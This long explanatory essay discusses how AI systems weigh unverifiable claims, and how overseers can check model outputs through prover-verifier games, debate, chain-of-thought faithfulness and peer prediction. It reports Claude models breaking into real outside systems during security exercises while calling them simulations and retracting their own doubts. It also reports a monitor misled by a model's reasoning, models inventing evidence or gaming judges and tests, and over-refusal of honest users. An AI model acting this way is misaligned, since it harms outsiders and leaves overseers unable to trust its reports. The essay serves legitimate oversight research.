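The harm of 2 is an average over people who lie about being nurses, most of whom aren't dangerous. They may just be curious, or may be looking after a sick parent. If one in ten would use the answer to hurt somebody, and that does harm of 20, the average is 2. A real nurse could misuse the answer too, so the credential is only a rough guide to whether someone will do harm with it.

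The claim makes no difference for very mild or very dangerous questions. If the harm were 0.1, the threshold would be 9 percent and the chatbot should answer everybody. If the harm were 20, the threshold would be 95 percent and the chatbot should refuse even when 71 percent of claims are true. Similarly, soft information was useful to mortgage lenders only when an applicant's hard information was middling.

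### Everyone who might send the message

If a chatbot relied on the 71 percent figure and answered, the figure would soon be out of date, because the chatbot's answers would teach people to make the claim. A borrower who fools a loan officer has fooled only one person, but the same AI model may talk to millions of people, and a phrase that works on it can spread online in an afternoon. The chatbot's answer is in effect a policy for everyone who might send that message, including people who will send it only because it works.

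With these numbers, believing the claim is worthwhile only if fewer than 5 of the 80 non-nurses lie. Only honesty and inconvenience keep the number that low. If the chatbot stops believing the claim, people have no reason to lie, so the remaining claims are mostly true and believing them seems worthwhile again. Head office went through a similar cycle with the officer who added $50,000 to every loan.

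Many real people wouldn't lie to a chatbot even if they would benefit, so developers need to measure how often users make false claims. A developer could choose a random group of users, have the chatbot give them answers it would otherwise withhold if they make a particular claim, and see whether the group starts making that claim more often.

Claims are much easier to deal with when they give the assistant a reason to be more cautious. A user who writes that she is 14, or that she is recovering from an addiction, gets a more careful answer. She has little reason to lie, and not much is lost if she does.

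The setting can also matter more than the claim. Suppose a hospital offers the chatbot to its staff, and 90 of every 100 users are nurses. The chatbot should give the answer to anyone who asks, since 90 percent is well above two-thirds. The hospital has hardened the claim by checking badges at login. The chatbot cannot verify this, but the hospital, unlike an anonymous user, has a reputation to lose and an account that the developer can close.

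### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to describe and train the behavior it wants from its Claude models, recommends something close to the reasoning above. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the document suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them. Depending on how much harm a request could do, Claude might refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, or help even if most senders had bad intentions. The document also recommends more scrutiny for requests to unlock behaviors than for requests to be more careful.

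Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules. But they concede that rules make a model harder to manipulate, and they favour firm commitments where people would otherwise have a reason to manipulate it. If Claude had a rule that stating a profession never unlocks anything, nobody would gain by lying about it, but the 10 honest nurses would get no answer. They consider that a real drawback and write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". Anthropic also gives Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, which often contain context the model lacks.

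OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The latest version, released on October 29, 2026, has five core values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to judge what people intend.

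The core of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a chain of command, which OpenAI described in March 2026 as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025) gave quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged.

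A chain of command settles whose instructions an AI agent should follow, but not whose statements are true. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay all approved invoices, and the agent finds an email stating that the director has approved one of them. The email has no authority to order a payment, but the user has already ordered it, so the agent only has to decide whether the email is good evidence of approval. Anthropic's constitution comes closer to covering this case. If another AI agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and should check consequential approvals against whatever else it knows.

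OpenAI and Anthropic differ mostly in emphasis. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. His earlier commentary, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, includes claims of authority among the questions still to settle.

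OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly on simulations. Under OpenAI's new rule, a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task description calls the task a simulation. The rule is at the "root" level, so developers and users can't override it. Anthropic's constitution expresses the same idea as advice, telling Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. In 2026, several Claude models did roughly the opposite of what the constitution advises.

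### Exercises that reached the real internet

Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did, and it got into real systems belonging to outsiders.

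The people running the exercises believed the instructions were accurate, so considering the source's motives would not have helped the models. The first disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the targets in their reasoning as part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their written reasoning.

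The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model each output it had received during the incident, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for 1 percent of its actions. The test doesn't show how often a fresh copy would mistake a genuine simulation for the real world, but the gap is too large to be explained by unclear evidence alone.

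The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes to the record to see what would have stopped the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to its fictional target's.

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | At one point it noted in 88% of replays that the target might be real, up from 11%, but it acted about as often |
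| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never published the software by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | It accessed the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always just to read something |
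| Opus 4.7 | A note in its instructions prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 fits the description of misplaced trust fairly well. When the researchers asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89 percent of the time, but it also said 75 percent of the time that it had authorization. Its reasons were that it could reach the company from the exercise and that the names matched. When they asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission. It apparently had enough information to doubt the claim but didn't question it until it was asked.

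Trust explains less of Mythos 5's behavior. More evidence changed what the model wrote but had little effect on its actions. The claim that everything was simulated was also convenient, because it let the model continue its task. In the Indian experiment on pay, loan officers with lenient incentives came to believe that the same loans were safer. Something similar may have happened with Mythos 5, although Anthropic didn't find a definite cause in the model's training.

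Under the action rule, even a small doubt should have been enough to stop Mythos 5. When the researchers once asked it for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5 percent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered this to 1 or 2 percent, or less. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 and damaging a real company does harm of 100. The model should then act only if the probability that the target is simulated is above 99 percent, so neither 95 nor 98 percent is enough. Across all the cases in which it acknowledged some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back 7 percent of the time.

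The claim even misled the automated monitor that Anthropic ran over the record to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it couldn't. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Over 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 31 and 33 percent of runs, respectively, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the test can't show how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

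OpenAI's rule on side effects seems well suited to these incidents, because describing an exercise as a simulation is no longer enough for a model to treat its effects as unreal. An explicit instruction to do so is still enough, and an honest operator with a misconfigured system could give one. Mowshowitz also asks why the rule mentions only side effects. In Opus 4.7's reasoning, its attack on the wrong company was the task itself rather than a side effect.

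People have also misled Claude on purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign whose operators had first tricked the model with extended role-playing, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025).

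### Refusing honest people

Anthropic's replays don't establish that models should believe less of what they are told, because the right decision in every replay was to stop. A model that refused every security exercise would have had a perfect record, even though companies need people, and increasingly AI models, to test their defences.

The classifiers that screen for cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products would have blocked the three incidents that the company investigated in depth, but also the legitimate part of the exercise. They would have done so within the first few pages of text, probably because the instructions describe an offensive exercise. Anthropic leaves the classifiers out of these evaluations because they flag so much.

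Wrongly refusing people leaves fewer traces than wrongly helping them. If the chatbot rejects all claims to be a nurse, 10 honest nurses go without an answer, and none of them will appear in an incident report. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) argues that organizations give wrongful refusals too little weight because the harm falls on someone else. The paper uses the same sort of threshold as the action rule, one that depends on how harmful each of the two errors is and how many people deserve trust to begin with.

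A wrong guess about how many askers are nurses is hard to correct. Suppose a developer thinks that only 5 of the 100 askers are nurses, when the real number is 20. The same calculation as before then gives 2.5 true claims and 4.75 false ones, so a claim seems to be true only 34 percent of the time. The chatbot therefore refuses everyone who makes the claim, though 71 percent of them are telling the truth. The people it refuses don't come back with their licences, so the developer doesn't find out which claims were true, and may even take the high number of refusals as proof that the public lies a lot. The lender, similarly, never found out about the nine good borrowers its officer turned down.

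Knowles and colleagues describe how Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions on the assumption that many claimants were cheating. Thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to. The notices cited a "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", which under such a system can mean a missing signature. They also give a statistical reason to expect such errors, which is that when a system requires near certainty before classifying anyone as trustworthy, its decisions depend on extreme cases, where weak and possibly meaningless signals can decide the outcome.

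They also propose that such experiences help explain why so much of the public distrusts AI. They present this as an exploratory theory and support it with examples. It remains untested, but the argument about hidden errors doesn't depend on it.

A fair experiment on chatbots would have to count both errors: refusing real nurses and helping people who aren't nurses. Researchers could recruit both groups, let them ask for the same information in their own words, and record how often the model helped or refused each group. They would also need to pay the non-nurses for getting an answer. Without that payment, the experiment would measure the 5 percent case but not the 50 percent one.

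### Asking, limiting and undoing

An agent that cannot check a claim can believe it, refuse to act on it, or ask someone who knows. Suppose an agent finds an email saying that the director has approved a $40,000 payment to a new supplier, and that 5 percent of such emails are false. Paying on time earns a $200 discount, and asking the director costs $20 in delay and interruption.

| What the agent does | If the approval is real | If it is false | Average |
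|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | +$200 | −$40,000 | −$1,810 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks the director first | +$180 | −$20 | +$170 |
| Pays in a way that lets it recover 95% of the money | +$200 | −$2,000 | +$90 |

Under the action rule, the agent would have to be 99.5 percent sure before paying at once. If it can recover most of the money, 91 percent is enough. Asking is better still, because it is a small inconvenience compared with the possible loss. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's latest Spec recommends much the same: if a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover all the possibilities, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative if necessary.

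Asking the director works here because the answer comes from the director, not from whoever wrote the email. Asking works less well with the nurse. The chatbot could ask her something only a nurse would know, but someone pretending to be a nurse can get the answer from another chatbot, just as weak programmers can now get a tailored cover letter from one.

The chatbot could instead give everyone a more limited answer, such as the maximum safe daily dose, the signs of an overdose and what to do about one. Say this answer is worth 0.7 to a nurse, and anyone else who gets it suffers or causes 0.1 of harm on average. If all 100 people get it, the result is 14 − 8 = +6, which is better than the +2 from believing claims when hardly anyone lies. This approach also gives nobody a reason to lie, and it helps the 10 nurses who never mentioned their job.

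Some questions don't have a useful limited answer. A nurse treating a patient may need the exact figure the chatbot withholds. In that case, the best solution is probably for her employer to give her access through a system that has checked who she is.

In Anthropic's replays, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. So a warning given to an agent at the start of a job lasting many hours may do very little. An operator would do better to repeat it before each risky step, which takes little effort.

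Another measure is to let the model quit. One of the four models was an internal research model whose target had shut down partway through the exercise. In some replays, the researchers told this model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Each time, it quit within four steps of finding the target gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit its exercise eight times, but the command didn't work, and it went on to break into someone else's system.

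A fresh copy of the model could also review the evidence before a risky step, much as a new officer takes over a borrower's file. The 79 percent figure suggests that a copy with no history of pursuing the task would judge the evidence more soberly. The monitor's results suggest that the first copy might persuade the reviewer, so the reviewer should probably see the raw outputs without the first copy's reasoning.

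Checking later is the hardest of these remedies for a chatbot. Knowles and colleagues suggest that a system randomly pick some people close to its threshold, trust them, and see what they do. A lender can do this because it sees who repays. A chatbot mostly doesn't see what people do with its answers, and it can't take a dangerous one back. They also suggest passing uncertain cases to a person, which is practical for loans but less so for a service with a billion users.

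An agent that pays invoices is more like the lender. The company can pick 100 approval emails a month and ask the director about each one, whether or not the agent has paid. If 5 are false, the estimate of 5 percent was about right. If the number later rises to 20, people have learned what to write to get the agent to pay.

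## Training language models to give answers that can be checked

If an agent pays a false invoice, the company can find out by asking the director. Some AI recommendations are harder to check because nobody in the company understands the subject well enough. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2018). Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator based on physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they reject every such design, they lose the benefit of any work the AI could have done that they can't explain.

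The AI and its overseer are now in the same position as the loan officer and head office. Developers have tried to avoid the dilemma by training models to write answers that a less capable checker can verify.

### Inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano used the term "inaccessible information" for things a model may have worked out but that its trainers can't reliably get it to report. By his definition, information is accessible if the trainers can check it themselves, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. The *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* lists his examples.

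| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What Alice is thinking |
| What my financial statement shows | How much money I really have |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a part has damage that is hard to see |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether it is correct |

The reply describes a world where machine learning exists but Newton's laws haven't been discovered. Astronomers there train a model that predicts the planets' positions very well, and they want it to explain the motion too. They can reward it for short, plausible explanations, but they don't know the true laws, so they can't check the explanations against them. They are therefore training the model to write whatever they find plausible.

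Some soft information can be checked later. A loan officer's belief that a borrower will repay is soft, but the bank can check it once the loan comes due. The bank may never learn what the borrower was thinking when he signed.

Training a language model on questions with known answers may not make it honest on questions without them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The trainers ask it about the diamond in simple cases and reward correct answers. The AI might learn to report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it might learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. An AI with either habit answers every training question correctly. Their answers differ only when someone tampers with the camera too cleverly for people to notice, and then an AI with the second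 habit reports that the diamond is safe. If some of the trainers' own answers were wrong, an AI with the second habit scores higher in training, because it reproduces their mistakes.

### How a prover-verifier game works

Sometimes a bad explanation is all that prevents an overseer from checking an answer. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this problem at OpenAI, using grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

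The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it. The prover gets one of two roles at random. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns a reward for an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier. Each round of training has three steps:

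1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture from earlier provers and the known answers.
2. They hold the verifier fixed and train the prover in both roles, in the main runs until its wrong solutions are as convincing as its right ones.
3. They add the new solutions to the mixture and start again with a fresh verifier and prover.

The game is designed to achieve two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Completeness alone is not enough, because a verifier that accepted everything could have it. In theory, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties can hold, but the proof assumes a prover that could write any solution, which real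 models only approximate.

A bank could do something similar by paying one of its officers to write persuasive false reports and training its reviewers to spot them.

### The legibility tax

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the prover now solved many more problems. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot, though that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

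Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to give checkable answers solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct, a difference known as the legibility tax.

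Whether the tax is worthwhile depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and each right answer the overseer uses adds 1 to the total value. If she can't read the answers, she has to use all of them or none. If she can read them, suppose she accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. The table shows the total value for different amounts of damage per wrong answer used.

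| Model | Wrong answer costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right, unreadable, all used | 60 | 20 | −120 |
| 60% right, readable | 50 | 42 | 14 |
| 80% right, readable | 70 | 66 | 52 |

The unreadable model is the better of the first two only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.6. For a particle accelerator, the readable model would be much better. But the option in the last row is much better than either, so the legibility tax may not be necessary.

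### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax because their prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to turn its working into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only to be correct and then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote the solver's solutions for a small verifier and had to keep the final answer. In its sneaky role, the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost reward for making the solution convincing.

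| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

Translation barely reduced accuracy. The 22.3 percent is a poor measure of the older method, though, because Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm, and stopped at the fourth round. They also note that their prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the drop.

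The models were already small and old by early 2026, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and 1.5 billion for the verifier. The problems were school mathematics, and training required a known correct answer to each one. Most importantly, nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

One of their samples suggests that this can't be taken for granted. A librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The translator's first version was wordy but included every step. After eight rounds of training, the translator gave 42 for the first day and 126 for the second, then went straight to the correct answer, 168. The sneaky version gave the same two numbers but answered 126. Both leave out the addition, which is the step that shows which answer is right. A reader can easily supply that step here, but might not be able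 to in a harder proof.

### What a translator cannot supply

In these experiments, the verifier could see the whole problem but couldn't solve it. Both results therefore concern hard-to-read reasoning that a good enough translator can make readable. The loan officer's difficulty is often different, because head office would understand her reasoning but can't confirm what she saw.

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan to the owner of the printing shop. It could have reached that view in several ways.

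| Basis for the model's judgment | What a clear explanation would do |
|---|---|
| Among 3,000 bank transactions, her second-largest customer has paid later each month | The overseer can look up the payments and see for herself |
| Many faint cues in the file resemble those in old loans that went bad | The overseer can see the cues but can't tell from them how much they matter |
| The owner hesitated when asked about deliveries, in a phone call that nobody recorded | The overseer understands the claim but can't confirm it |

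Translation solves the problem in the first case. In the last, the translator can describe the hesitation clearly, but that doesn't help the overseer check it. If she accepts only reasons she can confirm, she loses the information however well the model writes. Neither prover-verifier experiment measured that loss.

The middle case resembles face recognition, which Kirchner and colleagues give as an example of where their method is hard to apply. People recognize a face easily but can't explain in words how they know whose it is. The overseer would have to rely on the model's record on old loans instead.

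In the last case, recording the call would let the overseer hear the hesitation herself, though she might not think it meant anything.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The clear, checkable reason a model gives for its answer may not be what led it to that answer. Researchers can test this by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as an answer suggested by the user. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

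In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, using 498 questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. The method comes from a 2025 paper by Chen and co-authors (not the Chen of the Zhejiang study), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

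The rates depend a good deal on how researchers count. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on which text the overseer reads. By a simple keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their working about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 percent of the time.

A model may also be committed to using a hint before it writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple statistical tests, called probes, on models' internal activity. Probes applied before the reasoning began predicted the use of a hint as well as another language model did after reading all of the reasoning.

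Written reasoning can still be useful to an overseer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. OpenAI also argues that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard. If a model leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that has this fact can still follow the argument. This is fair when anyone can fill in the missing step, but if a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's accent and writes about her cash flow instead, no reader can tell from the explanation that her accent mattered.

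Whether an explanation needs to describe how the model reached its answer depends on what the explanation is for. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader verify the answer, from an account of how the model reached it. A valid proof is valid however the model found it. But US lenders must give refused borrowers the actual reason, so a lender would break the law by giving a translator's reason that was sound but different from the actual one. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" only in the sense that its final answer matches the solver's.

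### Rewarding a model for being believed

In both prover-verifier experiments, the trainers knew the right answers, so the helpful prover or translator got no reward for making a wrong answer convincing. Without known answers, trainers may have little to reward except the checker's approval. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, its accuracy fell below 20 percent in the early rounds.

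*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied what models learn from this kind of reward, using criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and another model played a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue, and its reward depended almost entirely on how much its arguments raised the juror's probability of convicting. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, the researchers could look for claims the prosecutor had made up.

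When a juror began only 10 percent convinced, the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's belief by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. After training, it also invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. The invention carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the model had not trained on. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with success, but the reward didn't favour them over invention.

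The model wasn't always lying in the ordinary sense, because it didn't always recognize its inventions. The researchers took invented claims and asked versions of the model from different stages of training whether the evidence supported them. Later versions were worse at recognizing the same claims as inventions, and every version did worse when asked in the role of prosecutor. An overseer who asked the model whether it believed its own argument would therefore miss many of the inventions. Training the model to detect them didn't reliably make it more honest either.

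The best results came from combining instructions on acceptable methods, a small number of honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. But penalizing invented evidence requires a list of the real evidence. A lender has no such list for an unrecorded phone call, so a model rewarded for convincing the overseer could invent a hesitation on the call without being penalized.

### Debate

Another approach is AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue about an answer, and a person or weaker model judges who won. The judge doesn't need to understand everything, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to a small point.

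*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large piece of software. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value. The two trace the function line by line until they disagree only about which version of a code library the company uses. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

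In 2018, 80,000 Hours noted that nobody knew whether honesty was always the best way to win a debate. A dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, in which she breaks an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of which is false. Her opponent may know that there is a mistake but be unable to find it.

In prover-estimator debate, one model, Alice, breaks her argument into claims, and her opponent, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw in a bad argument, Bob can assign low probabilities and Alice loses because she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

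The protocol also rejects some good arguments. Alice needs a stable version of her argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. If there isn't one, she loses even when she is right. The researchers corrected the definition of stability in a later version of the paper, after finding an error in their main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Its main example shows why stability matters. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob can check ten of them at random and will find a mistake about 96 percent of the time. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake is enough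 to overturn her argument, and ten random checks would find a single mistake only 20 percent of the time. Under the protocol, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which is a stronger guarantee than before. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it uses only people's judgments and nothing about how they reach them. So an overseer who relies on debate has to give up some true conclusions that rest on delicate arguments, however good the debaters are.

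Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse.

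Debate may be more valuable during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The reward kept rising, but accuracy eventually fell because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent without it. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 percent.

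Without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer critiques, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. The researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, which fixed this but left less room to explain a complicated mistake.

These two experiments concern differences in ability. Debate has generally worked better in experiments where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. That seems closer to the loan officer's situation, except that in much of that work the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the text, like Stein's managers who can sometimes prove what they have found. Debaters could not do this if they were arguing about a hesitation in an unrecorded call.

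### Work that nobody can score

Li and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress in AI has come from tasks that a computer can score. A program can compare a number with the right answer, check a formal proof or run tests on code. Kenton and colleagues list tasks without a known answer, including summarizing long documents, open-ended research and weighing conflicting values.

Many tasks include some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. Li and colleagues describe an AI agent that carries out a social science project. A program can confirm that the agent's code runs. But a good researcher also knows not to calculate hundreds of statistics and write about whichever is most surprising, and nobody may think to put that in the instructions. If the reward covers only what the program can confirm, training doesn't directly teach the agent this restraint, and it may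 teach the opposite if surprising results score well.

Christiano compares this to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on numbers that are easy to measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because the tests don't measure maintainability or goodwill. Similarly, a lender's model trained to predict default might become excellent at that without learning anything about whether the loan helped the borrower, which no one records.

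Sloppy checks can do more harm than the over-documentation in Stein's model. When a coding exercise is badly set up, models often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases this has led them to behave dishonestly on unrelated tasks.

Good habits that a model learns on tasks trainers can score may still carry over to other tasks. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on a wide range of subjects with known answers would make explanations clearer in other subjects. Developers could test this by training a model on mathematics and code, then checking its explanations in a subject such as chemistry, where they also know the answers. Success would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the model reports honestly on questions nobody can answer. For those questions, developers would need a way to score reports without knowing the answer, which peer prediction attempts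 to provide.

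## Scoring language models' reports without knowing the answer

Two loan officers who know the same shop owner can each report whether she is honest, but head office may never learn which of them was right. Peer prediction can score their reports without the right answer, because it scores each report by how well it helps predict someone else's. Prover-verifier games, by contrast, need a known answer to every training question. Economists developed peer prediction for product reviews and surveys, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have since used it to train and test language models.

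### Why paying for agreement doesn't work

Restaurants and grant proposals have no official quality that anyone can look up. Other outcomes exist but stay private, or arrive too late to influence the person reporting. Some depend on the report itself, as when an admissions committee member vetoes a student, which guarantees that the result matches her low opinion. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed peer prediction for cases like these in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005).

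Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other discourages anyone with an unusual experience from reporting it. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers have a good experience 85 percent of the time if the product is good and 45 percent of the time if it is poor. After one buyer has a bad experience, the product is more likely to be poor, but the next buyer still has a 54 percent chance of a good experience. If the first buyer's pay depends on matching the next review, she has a better chance of being paid if she lies and reports a good experience.

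Miller and his co-authors instead turn the buyer's report into a forecast of the next review. If she reports a bad experience, the system forecasts a 54 percent chance that the next review will be good. If she reports a good one, it forecasts 71 percent. It then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster her best expected score when she states her true probabilities. One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Under this rule, a buyer who had a bad experience scores −0.69 on average if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. The truth scores better because 54 percent is what she would believe herself if she did the calculation.

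The scheme is incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is a participant's best strategy if the others are honest. The system can add a constant to every score so that nobody ends up paying to take part, and multiply every score to reward more effort or outweigh a conflict of interest.

But the system needs the 50, 85 and 45 percent figures, and the buyer has to agree with them. A large review site can estimate the figures from past ratings, although a bank can't do this when it lends to a new kind of business.

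### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a method that doesn't need these figures. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

In slides about their work, Qiu and colleagues use a geometry puzzle to show why this can work. The puzzle is to find how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, but 3 seems obvious, and the people who set the question for the SAT, the American college entrance test, in 1982 got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can easily guess that many people will say 3, while someone who says 3 probably expects nearly everyone to agree.

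Suppose 30 people in 100 answer 4 and predict that 20 percent of the group will answer 4. The other 70 answer 3 and predict that 5 percent will answer 4.

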